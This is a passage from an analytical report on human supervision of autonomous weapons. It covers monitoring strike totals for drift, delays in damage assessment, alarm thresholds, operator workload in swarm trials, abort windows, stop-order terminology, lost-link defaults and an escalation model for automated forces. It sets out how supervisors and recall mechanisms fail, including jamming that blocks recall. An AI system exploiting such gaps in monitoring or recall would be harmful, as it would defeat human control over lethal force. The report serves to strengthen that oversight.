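How well advance limits work therefore depends heavily on where the weapons are used. A twelve-hour order may stay sound throughout over open sea, but over farmland where the front moved yesterday, it may be out of date before the second pair of drones takes off. Deveraux expects that the first autonomous weapons will probably be kept far from civilians and friendly troops, partly to build confidence in them.

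## How would a supervisor know when to step in?

An officer who supervises a force without judging each strike mostly sees how many attacks the machines made in the past hour, on what and where. To notice trouble early, the officer has to spot a change in these totals, which are available at once but hard to interpret. Much clearer evidence comes when somebody confirms that the force hit the wrong thing, but that can take weeks.

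### What a supervisor can watch

Santoro's essay for the Modern War Institute proposes that supervisors watch for drift in attack patterns and for anomalous outputs. It doesn't specify which figures to display, but five are fairly obvious.

| Sign | When it is available | What a change may mean | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement rate | At once | The software accepts weaker evidence than before | The enemy has attacked |
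| Target mix | At once | The software mistakes one kind of object for another | The enemy has brought up new equipment |
| Location | At once | Attacks are creeping towards a town | The front has moved |
| Machine confidence | At once | The sensors are meeting unfamiliar objects | Fog |
| Confirmed errors | Hours to months later | The force is hitting the wrong things | A run of bad luck |

Suppose a force makes 42 strikes an hour, the average pace on the first day of the campaign against Iran. Suppose also, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the strikes are wrongful, meaning they hit something the force should not have attacked. Then a software update makes the machines classify some tractors as rocket launchers, and the share rises to 10 per cent.

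If the force keeps hitting as many genuine targets as before, the total rises by only about four strikes an hour. The hourly count would commonly vary by six or seven by chance, so the supervisor would probably see nothing odd. But if launchers normally make up one strike in twenty, or about two an hour, the tractors raise that figure to about six. A supervisor who counts each type of target separately should notice within two or three hours. Somebody then has to check the images, because the enemy may really have brought up more launchers.

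Any such comparison needs a baseline, and in war the baseline changes quickly. Five days after the war against Iran began, Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) put the total at just over 2,000 targets, about half of them from the first day, which suggests that the pace had dropped steeply. An alarm that compared each day's number of targets with the previous day's would have gone off when nothing was wrong.

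Watching for changes also cannot reveal a fault that was there from the start. Lavender's known error rate was about 10 per cent, so a monitor that treated its usual behaviour as normal would never have raised an alert. The strike on the school at Minab was a single event beside a real naval installation, so it would hardly have changed any of the totals. Machine confidence has a similar weakness, because software that has learned the wrong thing can be wrong with high confidence.

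### Why damage reports come late

Armed forces call the check after an attack "battle damage assessment". Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?* sets out the three questions analysts try to answer: what physical damage the attack did, whether the target can still function, and how this affects the enemy's wider system. All three concern success against the enemy, but a supervisor looking for wrongful strikes needs to know whether the target matched its description in the file. For example, an analyst could report that a building was completely destroyed without discovering that it was a school.

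A drone may film a strike as it happens, but confirming that it hit the right building, or who was inside, often takes weeks. During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, NATO pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks, and film from their aircraft seemed to confirm it. Months later, a team on the ground confirmed that they had hit 93 and completely destroyed 26. Serbian forces had put out decoys and moved equipment at night. In Syria, reviews that relied on overhead images often missed civilians inside buildings, and officials later had to raise their casualty estimates substantially.

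Some damage is hidden from view. Several of the Iranian nuclear sites that American aircraft bombed lie under hundreds of feet of rock (Washington Times, 2026). An official finding of error can take even longer, as the months of waiting for the Pentagon's findings on Minab show.

AI speeds up the work that follows a damage report, but it doesn't help anyone collect evidence of the damage sooner. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven, combined with Claude, can review the reports and produce new target lists in minutes. The force may therefore choose its next targets before anybody knows whether the last ones were mistakes. If a report wrongly records a success, the software will base new target lists on that error.

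### Three hundred strikes before the alarm

The same illustrative force launches 42 strikes an hour. Even if assessors reported correctly on every strike exactly six hours after it, which is a generous assumption, the force would launch about 250 strikes before the first result came in.

A supervisor can't treat each error as an emergency, because even at 2 per cent the force makes about 20 a day. So a computer counts the errors in each batch of 50 assessed strikes and sounds an alarm if there are four or more. If a share *p* of strikes is wrongful and the errors are independent, the chance of an alarm is

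P = 1 − Σ C(50, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

C(50, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* strikes out of 50. When *p* is 2 per cent, the alarm sounds about 2 per cent of the time, and each of those alarms is false. When *p* has risen to 10 per cent, it sounds about 75 per cent of the time. The number of strikes that the force launches between the start of the fault and the earliest alarm is

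strikes per hour × hours until results + batch size = 42 × 6 + 50 ≈ 300.

By then, a little over seven hours have passed and about 30 strikes have been wrongful, compared with the normal six. One time in four, the first batch contains too few errors, so the supervisor has to wait for at least another 50 results.

Lowering the threshold would catch more faults in the first batch, at the price of more false alarms.

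| Errors in 50 that trigger the alarm | False alarms at 42 strikes an hour | Chance of catching the rise in the first batch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Three every two days | 89 per cent |
| 4 | One every three days | 75 per cent |
| 5 | One every two weeks | 57 per cent |

None of these settings changes the 250 strikes that the force launches before the first result. Faster results would help far more. If they came after one hour, the earliest alarm would follow about 90 strikes. Slowing to ten strikes an hour, with results after six hours, would also help. The earliest alarm would follow 110 strikes, although it would take 11 hours to sound.

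Real assessments are also less accurate. If assessors recognise only half of the wrongful strikes, which the experience in Syria makes plausible, the error rate they see rises from 1 to 5 per cent. An alarm set at four errors then catches the change in the first batch only about 24 per cent of the time. And if results take two weeks, a force that makes 340 strikes a day, the average for the Iran campaign, launches nearly 4,800 before it gets the first result, more than a third of that campaign's total.

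### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers who study teams of people and robots use a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can handle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the usual formula:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT.

Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the robot then needs the person's attention. If a drone can fly for nine minutes by itself and then needs one minute of help, fan-out, the number of drones one person can manage at once, is ten.

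Measured fan-out varies a lot because both times depend on the task and the software. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) recounts early experiments by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight. Other work has found eight to twelve. In a simulated search and rescue mission, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of only 1.66, which rose to 2.30 when the robots could plan for themselves.

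By this formula, a person with ten of those drones is busy every minute and can keep up only if the drones ask for help one after another. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator helping ten robots with tasks such as handling test tubes would be busy between 8.5 and 31 per cent of the time on average, but warns that these averages don't limit how many robots call at once. In war, drones will often call at once because a jammer can affect every drone in the area. If ten drones lose their way together and each needs a minute of help, the last one waits nine minutes.

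A more basic problem in targeting is that a drone can attack the wrong truck without giving any sign that it needs attention, unlike a drone that gets stuck. If researchers measure neglect time by whether the drone keeps working, better autonomy will raise fan-out even when the drone picks the wrong targets. Fan-out then measures how many machines a person can keep busy, which may be many more than the person can keep from making mistakes.

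### What happened in the swarm trials

The best-known field test came from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms for fighting in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports workload measurements for the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm at the programme's final exercise in November 2021. On most days the swarm had 80 to 90 real drones and ground robots, plus some simulated ones. The commander wore a virtual reality headset and gave orders, such as to survey a building. Software chose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route.

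Adams and colleagues estimated commanders' workload every five seconds, largely from heart rate, breathing and voice. Only about 3 per cent of some 12,000 estimates counted as overload, and they conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots. The commanders did cope, but when they were overloaded matters more here than how often. The work was hardest when the commander knew least about the swarm. The longest overload lasted just over four minutes, while a commander was struggling to get the system working after network failures, with hardly any vehicles in the air. On another day, the longest came while the same commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active. The other commander said "We were flying blind" about giving orders when the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date.

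Both commanders had been on the project for four years, so newcomers would probably do worse. The visual part of the workload estimates came from a model, because the headset could not track the commanders' eyes. More importantly for targeting, enemies, civilians and bombs were represented by printed tags that the robots could read easily, so the exercise didn't test whether a commander would notice that a robot had mistaken a civilian for a fighter.

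A smaller experiment did test what supervisors know. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced drone pilots supervise simulated building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused each seven-minute mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilots questions such as how many drones had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop in the next minute.

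| Drones | Score for knowing the drones' status (maximum 1) | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected by the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 32.1 | about 480 |

Going from five drones to ten nearly doubled the work done, but the pilots' knowledge of their drones fell by about a quarter. A commander judging by output would have called ten drones a success, and probably 15 as well. With 15, pilots tended to leave the drones to themselves and respond only to alerts. Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, and their scores varied widely, but the drop in knowledge at ten drones is large enough to take seriously.

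There may be no single limit on how many drones one person can supervise. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the limit varies too much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour. They showed 34 people short clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones, one of which vanished, and asked for its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips barely affected accuracy, but accuracy fell when the swarm suddenly grew by eight or more. Although the participants were members of the public watching coloured dots, not military staff in a headquarters, the result suggests that a supervisor who takes over a colleague's drones during a battle is likely to miss more just after the handover.

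In DARPA's CODE programme, one commander supervised several aircraft, in some trials without communications or GPS (*GURU*, 2026). A commander who has lost contact with an aircraft can't watch it, so during those periods supervision could only have come from the instructions the aircraft already had.

### Long watches and false alarms

The OFFSET commanders were never underloaded, according to the estimates, but an officer whose force is running smoothly may have very little to do. Hunt and colleagues note that too little work may harm vigilance. Psychologists have known since their studies of tired radar operators in the Second World War that people who watch for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes a related "out-of-the-loop" problem, in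 which people perform badly because they are not engaged in the task, do not know its state or do not trust the system.

Long shifts can also strain supervisors. *From One to Many* (2024) found that the longer people worked with a swarm, the more emotionally aroused they became and the harder they found the task. One OFFSET commander reported consistent physical fatigue near the end of shifts longer than three hours.

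Shorter shifts help, and planting test cases would too. Airport security staff occasionally see fake images of weapons among the scans of real luggage, which keeps them alert and shows their managers how many they miss. A headquarters could do the same with invented errors in its strike reports, as long as nobody acts on them outside the exercise.

People tire of automated alarms that are often false. Suppose a real rise in wrongful strikes happens once a month. With the threshold at four errors, the illustrative force would have about 11 false alarms for each real one. An officer who has checked ten alarms and found nothing will be tempted to dismiss the next, which would usually be false too.

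The officer would do better to treat the alarm as a reason to look more closely. Four unrelated errors are probably bad luck, but if the software mistook four tractors in the same valley for launchers, it probably has a fault. The officer can then suspend attacks on launchers there while the rest of the force carries on. The check should use evidence that the targeting software did not produce, such as a different sensor or a report from the ground. Otherwise the alarm may miss the same errors that the weapon does.

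### Who may step in

Hepworth and colleagues list four functions of mission command: setting the intent, setting the roles, setting the constraints, and monitoring and assessing the situation. This makes the commander responsible for watching as well as for giving the original order. In practice a watch officer will do most of the watching, and needs to know in advance which actions they can take without asking. If reaching the commander for permission takes 20 minutes, the illustrative force launches another 14 strikes in that time.

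It therefore makes sense to let the watch officer pause the force without approval, but to require the commander's approval to resume. A needless one-hour pause postpones 42 strikes, while waiting an hour to pause a faulty force adds about three wrongful strikes. Where most targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow, a needless pause does little harm. During a missile attack on a ship it could be fatal, so the captain may want to keep the decision to pause.

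An officer who has the authority to step in may not use it. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp argue that states that field fully autonomous weapons must build in ways for people to re-enter the decision cycle. They expect officers to hesitate, because the better a machine's record, the more officers will doubt their own judgement when they disagree with it. They cite the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who declined to report a false warning of nuclear attack, as someone who did override a machine. They want armed forces to keep telling people that stepping in is desirable when the circumstances call for it.

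Jensen and Sharp would also hold officers responsible for interventions that make things worse, unless the decision was justifiable at the time. That exception is essential, but even with it, the incentives favour letting the machines continue. An officer who does so can point to the machines' record, while one who stops them and lets an enemy column escape has to defend a personal judgement. If the force investigates only interventions, officers will make fewer of them, so it should also investigate cases where someone should have stepped in but didn't. Writing the trigger for intervention into the orders would also help, because an officer who pauses attacks after four similar errors would then be following an instruction.

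Both OFFSET commanders said talking to other team members added to their workload, and one singled out a colleague who switched rapidly between asking for information and giving new tasks. This suggests that a superior should limit requests for explanations during an alarm, because repeated requests will make it harder to deal with. The other commander said there was no real mechanism for changing a mission plan in response to new threats, which suggests that one is needed. The commanders had to issue separate orders to the vehicles instead, and they found this slow and prone to error when they had to pick out each vehicle by hand.

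## Can an attack that has already started be stopped?

A watch officer who decides to halt a force must get the order to its machines in time for them to stop. The stopping delay is the time from the first sign of trouble until the machines stop. The abort window is the period after launch when a weapon can still be called off. Nobody can call off a shell once it leaves the barrel, but an operator may be able to call off an armed drone until a few seconds before it strikes.

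### From the first sign of trouble to the last weapon

| Step | What takes time | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | Waiting for reports and checking them | The hourly totals look normal |
| Somebody decides | Finding a person with the authority | Each officer thinks the decision belongs to another |
| Headquarters sends the order | Working out which units to stop | The order leaves out a unit, or is ambiguous |
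| The machines receive it | Relays, and repeats after interference | Jamming, hills, a missing code |
| The machines obey | Breaking off the current task | The software applies the order only to new targets |
| Weapons in flight turn away | Steering clear of the target | Too little time, fuel or safe ground |

Each step adds delay and another chance of failure. If each of the six steps independently works 95% of the time, the whole sequence works only about 74% of the time.

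Noticing that an attack should be stopped can take longer than all the other steps in stopping it combined. If the only evidence is a slow rise in wrongful strikes, noticing the problem may take hours, and a faster radio will make little difference. But sometimes the reason to stop is clear at once, such as when a pilot sees refugees on the road or a government agrees to a truce. Most of the delay then comes from the later steps, which a force can shorten with better equipment and practice.

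The U.S. Army (2020) tells units in its air defence manual to plan four ways of communicating (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency) and to make sure that a backup does not depend on the primary. This is hard to ensure because seemingly separate systems may share equipment. For example, two radios that use the same relay aircraft will both fail if the enemy shoots it down.

The machines also need proof that the order is genuine, or the enemy could recall them. Radio operators already have a procedure for this. In the list of code words that the U.S. Marine Corps (2025) shares with the other American services, "authenticate" is a request for the reply to a coded challenge. But such a check can also block a genuine order. In 2003 nobody had loaded the identification codes into the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, and a drone with the wrong codes would similarly reject its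 own commander's order. A force could reasonably require less proof for an order to stop than for an order to attack, because a false order to stop usually means a missed opportunity, whereas a false order to attack gets people killed. A short code that works only once, for one mission, would limit what an enemy could do after obtaining it.

### How long somebody can still call a weapon off

The times below are rough and vary with range and model.

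| Weapon | Time in flight | When somebody can still call it off |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | Up to a minute or two | Never |
| Ballistic missile | A few minutes to half an hour | Normally never |
| Interceptor | Seconds to a few minutes | In some types, until shortly before it hits |
| Cruise missile with a data link | Up to two hours or more | Until the final approach |
| Loitering munition with a wave-off | Minutes to hours | Until the last seconds of its dive |
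| Uncrewed aircraft carrying weapons | Hours | Until it releases a weapon |

Stopping an artillery attack means stopping the next shell. The code word "check fire" orders an immediate pause, and resuming fire may need coordination. A battery that fires one shell a minute and watches where each lands can stop after one mistake. If it fires 20 shells in the first minute, most will have landed or be in the air before an observer reports anything.

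A cruise missile is slow enough to give controllers more time to stop an attack. At 240 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, it needs about an hour to cover 900 kilometres. According to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk* (2025), a fact sheet from the US Navy's aviation procurement command, the version that entered service in 2004 has a two-way satellite link. Controllers can switch the missile to any of 15 preloaded targets, send it to new coordinates or have it circle while they decide. A planner could presumably make one of the 15 an empty stretch of desert, so that a controller could quickly divert the missile somewhere harmless.

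Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* (2015) describes a 2015 test by Raytheon and the Navy of a missile launched from the destroyer *Gridley*. The missile photographed the ground, sent the picture to a fleet headquarters, circled, and followed an order to change targets. Raytheon said that controllers at several headquarters could redirect many missiles at once. However, redirecting one missile in a planned test doesn't show that controllers could recall forty while the enemy jams the satellite link.

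An hour of flight time also doesn't help if nobody is looking for a mistake. The wall between the school at Minab and the naval installation had stood for about ten years when the Tomahawk hit. Even if that missile had a working link, a controller would have needed a reason to use it.

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it. Some models have a "wave-off", which lets the operator break off the dive so that the munition climbs and circles again. Suppose it dives 400 metres at 40 metres per second, which takes ten seconds. If the video and the command together lag by a second, the operator takes three seconds to react and the munition needs two to pull away, the wave-off takes six seconds in all. That leaves the operator the first four seconds of the dive to see that something is wrong. Four seconds is enough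 to spot a child running into the picture if the operator already knows the scene, but not to make sense of an unfamiliar one. An operator watching ten dives at once will miss most of what happens in them.

Interceptors leave even less time to abort. One that flies a kilometre per second and meets its target 12 kilometres away is in the air for 12 seconds. The Army board that investigated the 2003 shootdown of an F-18 found that the tactical director could still have aborted the interceptor after launch. To do so, he would have had to realise within seconds that he had launched it, possibly without meaning to, and that its target was an aircraft rather than the ballistic missile he took it for.

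Reusable uncrewed aircraft that carry bombs are the easiest to stop, because recalling the aircraft before it releases its bombs ends the attack. The American code word "abort" is used to end an attack at this stage, before the weapons are released. A single-use drone is itself the weapon, so the weapon is on its way as soon as the drone takes off.

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) score these differences in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. They study software that attacks computers, but two of their five measures would also suit drones. "Override" gets 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if aborting needs a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. "Time" ranges from 0, when an action becomes visible only as it becomes irreversible, to 1, when it is visible hours before then. Stuxnet, the program discovered in 2010 that damaged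 Iranian centrifuges, gets 0.29 for override and 0.35 for time.

Nayak and colleagues then add up the five measures, giving override a weight of 0.30 and time only 0.10. A weapon that leaves no time to press the abort button, but gets full marks on the other four measures, including override, scores 0.90 and clears 0.875, one of their illustrative pass marks. They guard against such cases by requiring a separate check of each measure. Because an abort button is useless without time to press it, that check matters more than the total.

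### Cease fire, cease engagement and hold fire

Air defence crews have distinct orders for stopping, and the main difference between them is what happens to missiles already in the air.

| Order | Effect on new shots | Missiles already flying |
|---|---|---|
| Cease fire | Crews stop firing but may keep tracking | Continue to the target |
| Cease engagement | Crews stop acting against one specified target | Continue to the target |
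| Engage hold | The system may not fire automatically at one specified target | Continue to the target |
| Hold fire | Crews stop firing, as an emergency | Crews must prevent them from intercepting, if technically possible |

"Hold fire" is a stronger order than "cease fire", although it sounds milder in everyday English. Suppose a battery has launched two interceptors at an aircraft and an officer realises it is friendly. "Cease fire" would stop the crew from launching a third interceptor but would not affect the two in flight. "Hold fire" would also tell the crew to stop those two, if the equipment allows it. The order is easy to confuse with "weapons hold", a standing status that restricts when crews may fire but does not affect missiles already in the air.

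The weaker orders exist because crews mostly stop firing to avoid wasting missiles. According to the U.S. Army, commanders normally order "cease fire" to keep two weapon systems from attacking the same target, and "engage hold" to prevent a second automatic shot while the first is still on its way. "Engage hold" applies only to Patriot and to THAAD, which defends against ballistic missiles. In both cases the commander wants the missile in flight to hit. Commanders use "hold fire" mainly to protect friendly and neutral aircraft.

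The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) gives "hold fire" and "cease fire" the same meanings. *Development Trend of U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* (Zhang and Yu, 2026) compares the 2025 edition of the Army's general air defence manual with the 2020 edition and finds more emphasis on distributed and networked operations, so a stop order would have to reach more machines. The services' shared list of code words, issued in April 2025, keeps the rule that missiles in flight continue under both "cease fire" and "cease engagement".

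These definitions are based on a distinction between a launcher and a missile. A drone that has taken off but not yet selected a target falls between the two. An engineer who programs "cease fire" as the manual defines it might let every drone in the air continue because it counts as already fired, while the commander who gives the order expects the drones to stop looking for targets. A force with such drones needs separate commands for halting launches, forbidding new targets and breaking off attacks under way, and its operators need to know which one they are sending.

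### When a machine receives nothing

A drone that has lost its link cannot receive a stop order, so the absence of an order does not show that nobody sent one. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand whether the drone will continue the attack, return or disarm itself if the link is lost.

The argument for letting a weapon continue its attack after it loses contact with its operators is that the enemy could otherwise defeat the attack with a jammer. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the alternative as a machine that "goes inert" just when the fighting is hardest. Continuing is most defensible against a fixed target that people checked shortly before launch, since cruise missiles without a data link have always worked this way. If the drone is still searching, nobody has yet seen what it will hit, so continuing is least defensible then.

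Returning saves the drone and lets people decide later whether to attack, which suits aircraft that a force means to reuse. But the drone needs enough fuel to get back. If it can fly for an hour and loses contact after 35 minutes on the way out, it can't return. It also needs to know where it is, and an enemy who jams the radio will often jam satellite navigation too. The drone's own side has to recognise it as it approaches, and somebody has to handle the live warhead when it lands.

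A single-use drone without enough fuel to return can disarm its warhead and come down in a place planners chose to avoid harm. The operator loses the drone, possibly to enemy engineers, and the falling machine can still hurt someone. The disarming mechanism can also fail, either leaving the warhead live or disarming it when it should detonate.

An enemy who knows which default the force has chosen can exploit it. If the drones return or disarm when jammed, a cheap jammer beside a headquarters protects it about as well as an air defence battery would. If they continue, the jammer no longer protects the headquarters, but it prevents the attacker from correcting a mistake. The enemy could draw the drones towards decoys parked in a town, then cut the link so that the attacking commander could not call them off. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly lists electronic warfare among the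 ways an opponent can turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness.

One compromise is to give drones permission that expires. The headquarters sends a regular signal, and a drone that has missed it for a set time gives up the attack. The time has to be longer than an ordinary gap in reception, such as a flight behind a hill, or drones will turn back for no reason. It also has to be short enough that a drone that loses the signal gives up before it reaches the target. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second and waits two minutes covers six kilometres before it gives up. If it is flying straight at its target, a jammer has to reach more than six kilometres from the target to save it. Shortening the wait to 30 seconds cuts the distance to 1.5 kilometres, so a weaker jammer is enough.

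The default can also depend on the target. A drone might continue its attack on a radar that people have confirmed, but break off an attack on any vehicle it selected itself. The enemy then gains little by jamming around the radar, and the commander keeps some protection against mistakes in targets that nobody has checked.

An air defence battery that loses contact may also keep fighting, but the American manual then makes its commander fully responsible for what the battery does or fails to do. For a drone, that responsibility has to rest with whoever chose its default response to losing contact.

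### Two hundred drones in the air

Suppose that 200 single-use drones are on their way to their targets and another 60 take off each minute. The commander orders a stop, and the order takes 90 seconds to reach the launch crews and the drones. If no drone has struck by then, the number in flight is

200 + 60 × 1.5 = 290.

Suppose also that 70 per cent have a working link and that 80 per cent of those are still inside the abort window. Then

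290 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 162

drones turn back and 128 carry on. Of those 128, 87 never receive the order, and 41 receive it too late.

To compare remedies, it helps to know how long after take-off a drone can still be stopped. If the drones have left at a steady one per second, the first has been flying for 290 seconds when the order to stop arrives. For the order to reach 80 per cent of them in time, a drone must still be stoppable up to 232 seconds after take-off.

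| Change | In flight when the order arrives | Turn back | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 162 | 128 |
| A second link that fails independently of the first | 290 | 211 | 79 |
| The order takes 30 seconds | 230 | 161 | 69 |
| Drones without a link abort by themselves | 290 | 232 | 58 |
| Only 20 drones leave each minute, from the start | 97 | 54 | 43 |

Staggered release leaves the fewest drones to carry on with the attack, but only because it puts a third as many in the air. The share that carries on is still 44 per cent. Staggered release suits a commander who can spread the attack over a longer time, and who can then see from the first strikes whether something is wrong before most of the drones have left.

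Among the changes that keep the attack at full strength, making drones abort by default when they lose their link helps most, provided they do so by the time the abort order reaches the rest. The drawback is that these drones also abort when the attack should continue. If 30 per cent of the drones always lose their link, the force wastes nearly a third of every attack. A quicker abort order saves almost as many people from a mistaken attack without weakening a sound one. With both changes, all 230 drones could in principle turn back, though the oldest would have two seconds to spare.

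The ranking also depends on where the links fail. The table assumes losses are scattered at random, but an enemy will often put jammers near the targets. Suppose every drone loses its link after 203 seconds of flight, which again leaves 87 of the 290 without one. The other 203 all turn back. A default to abort turns back at most 29 more, because the rest of the 87 are already past the window, so at least 58 carry on. With a 30-second order, 27 carry on, because the order reaches most of the drones before they fly into the jamming. A commander who expects jammers around the targets should work first on speeding up the order.

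### Why people hesitate to give the order

Equipment accounts for only part of the delay in stopping an attack. An attack also becomes harder to stop as other people act on the assumption that it will happen. If the drones are meant to destroy radars before piloted aircraft cross the front, recalling the drones leaves the pilots exposed, so the commander has to turn the aircraft back as well. Staff who have prepared for a week will also look for reasons to believe that the report of refugees is mistaken. Planning the stop together with the attack makes stopping easier, because everyone who depends on the drones will know what to do if the drones turn back.

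Stopping only part of an attack can also do harm. If it takes 200 drones to overwhelm the enemy's defences, the 128 that carry on may fail to destroy the target and still kill people around it. An officer who foresees this may prefer to let the whole attack run, but should weigh both outcomes first. If the target is wrong, as at Minab, fewer drones are better whether or not they get through.

Uncertainty about who has authority adds more delay. In American air defence, an Army officer commands the battery, but the area air defence commander, usually from the air component, controls when it fires. The Army places a fire control officer next to whoever can authorise engagements, around the clock, so that nobody has to search for the right person before orders reach the batteries. The U.S. Air Force warns that coordination between local, state and federal agencies could delay the defence of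 bases inside the United States. Tomahawk's controllers sit in several headquarters, which helps if one of them loses contact, but there is a risk that each will wait for another to act.

Halting launches is easier to reverse than recalling drones in flight. Halted drones stay on their racks and can leave ten minutes later, but a recall may destroy single-use drones that lack the fuel to return. The watch officer could therefore have standing authority to halt launches, while the commander decides whether to recall drones already in flight. In the example, stopping launches at once and recalling the other drones 90 seconds later would reduce the number that continue the attack from 128 to about 101.

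The commander will still fear stopping too soon, especially since the enemy may go on fighting, and war, as Scharre told 80,000 Hours, has no way to call a time-out. A simple rule makes the fear easier to weigh. If *p* is the chance that the attack is wrongful, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping a sound attack, stopping is better when

p > C / (C + H).

For a commander who thinks the harm three times as grave as the lost opportunity, the threshold is 25 per cent. That commander should stop the attack even on some reports that are probably false, which few people would do by instinct. Nobody can measure *H* and *C* exactly, and the law requires commanders to cancel some attacks regardless of what they would lose. But a commander who settles the rough ratio before launch doesn't have to work it out while the drones are flying.

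Waiting to be surer has a drawback too, because with the drones leaving one per second, each second of delay in the order adds about one strike. A one-minute call to a superior raises the number of drones beyond recall from 128 to 188. A force can measure its own delay by launching unarmed drones in an exercise and reporting refugees when the staff do not expect it. If the order takes four minutes, the commander should plan on 278 drones beyond recall.

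## What happens when two automated forces react to each other?

A commander who calls off an attack stops only one of the two forces. The enemy's machines may keep firing, and if they fire in response to strikes, each strike that landed before the order will trigger more. Such an exchange escalates when the number of strikes grows or when it spreads to more places or kinds of weapons.

A small error could start the fighting. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that an AI weapon patrolling a tense border might mistake warning shots for an attack and fire back. In *Computer says, “war”*, which is about the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) think underwater or aerial drones from two countries could react to each other until the incident became a war, or an automatic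 response to a cyber attack could start one. In either case, no leader would have chosen war. No war is known to have begun this way.

### A model of the exchange

A small model shows what decides whether an incident grows. Each strike draws an average of *r* strikes in reply, ten seconds later, and those strikes draw replies in turn. If the first strike is round zero, the number of strikes in round *n* is

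rⁿ.

If *r* is 1.5, half the strikes might draw one reply and the other half two. Round twelve comes after two minutes and contains 1.5¹² ≈ 130 strikes, bringing the total from both forces to nearly 390. A person who needs two minutes to understand the situation and act is only then ready to intervene. If *r* is 0.8, the same incident ends without intervention after an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 strikes.

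| Change | Round when the person acts | Strikes in that round | Strikes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1.5 replies after 10 seconds, person acts after two minutes) | 12 | 130 | 387 |
| The person acts after one minute | 6 | 11 | 32 |
| Both forces wait 30 seconds before replying | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| 1.2 replies per strike | 12 | 9 | 48 |
| 0.8 replies per strike | 12 | Fewer than one | 5 |

Acting in one minute instead of two helps enormously, but the benefit depends on the enemy's speed. If both forces cut their reply time from ten seconds to five, a person who has trained to act in one minute is again acting only at round twelve. A limit that keeps *r* below one still works when the machines get faster, because the exchange shrinks at any speed.

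One side can make the exchange shrink on its own, because its growth depends on the product of the two sides' reply rates. If the enemy sends 1.5 strikes for each one it receives, the exchange shrinks as long as the force answers fewer than two strikes in three. At just under two in three, it would fade very slowly. If the force answers two in five and fired the first strike by mistake, the whole incident averages about six strikes. The drawback is that most of the enemy's strikes go unanswered until a person decides otherwise.

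A fixed cap on replies is even simpler. If each side's machines can reply at most ten times without a person's approval, the automated exchange can't exceed 21 strikes, including the first, however high *r* is.

Peacetime incidents are a poor guide to *r*. If the number of replies varies randomly around an average of 1.5 (a Poisson distribution), about 42 per cent of incidents will die out by chance, and three in a row will do so about 7 per cent of the time. Two navies whose drones have exchanged fire three times without further trouble might conclude that their settings are safe, even though the fourth incident could escalate out of control.

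The model leaves out many features of real conflict. Forces run out of weapons and targets, and destroying a launcher prevents the replies it would have fired. Sinking a frigate will provoke more retaliation than hitting a decoy. Reply delays vary, third countries may join in, and a commander may escalate on purpose. The values of *r* are invented, and an armed force would have to estimate its own from its rules for returning fire and from guesses about the enemy's rules.

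Not all automation adds to *r*. A destroyer whose defences shoot only at incoming missiles gives the enemy nothing to reply to. If the captain also lets the ship fire automatically at the battery that launched them, that fire does add to *r*, because the enemy can reply to it.

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) draws on sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents. Perrow called a system tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly that people have little time to recover from a failure. In complex systems, people on the spot should generally make the decisions because they can see what is unusual, but tightly coupled systems need central control, which can act fast and consistently. Perrow thought that systems with both features therefore face a dilemma. Two automated forces reacting to each other would be both complex and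 tightly coupled. A reply limit eases the dilemma a little, because headquarters can set it in advance and every machine can apply it immediately, but it doesn't help headquarters learn whether the first shots were only a warning.

Johnson also argues that restricting AI to tactical decisions will do little to contain its strategic effects. In the model, each reply is a tactical decision, but together the replies cause the war.

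### The flash crash

Trading programs have reacted to one another at high speed for years, so writers on escalation often use financial markets as evidence. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This created a loop, because heavier trading by other programs made it sell faster.

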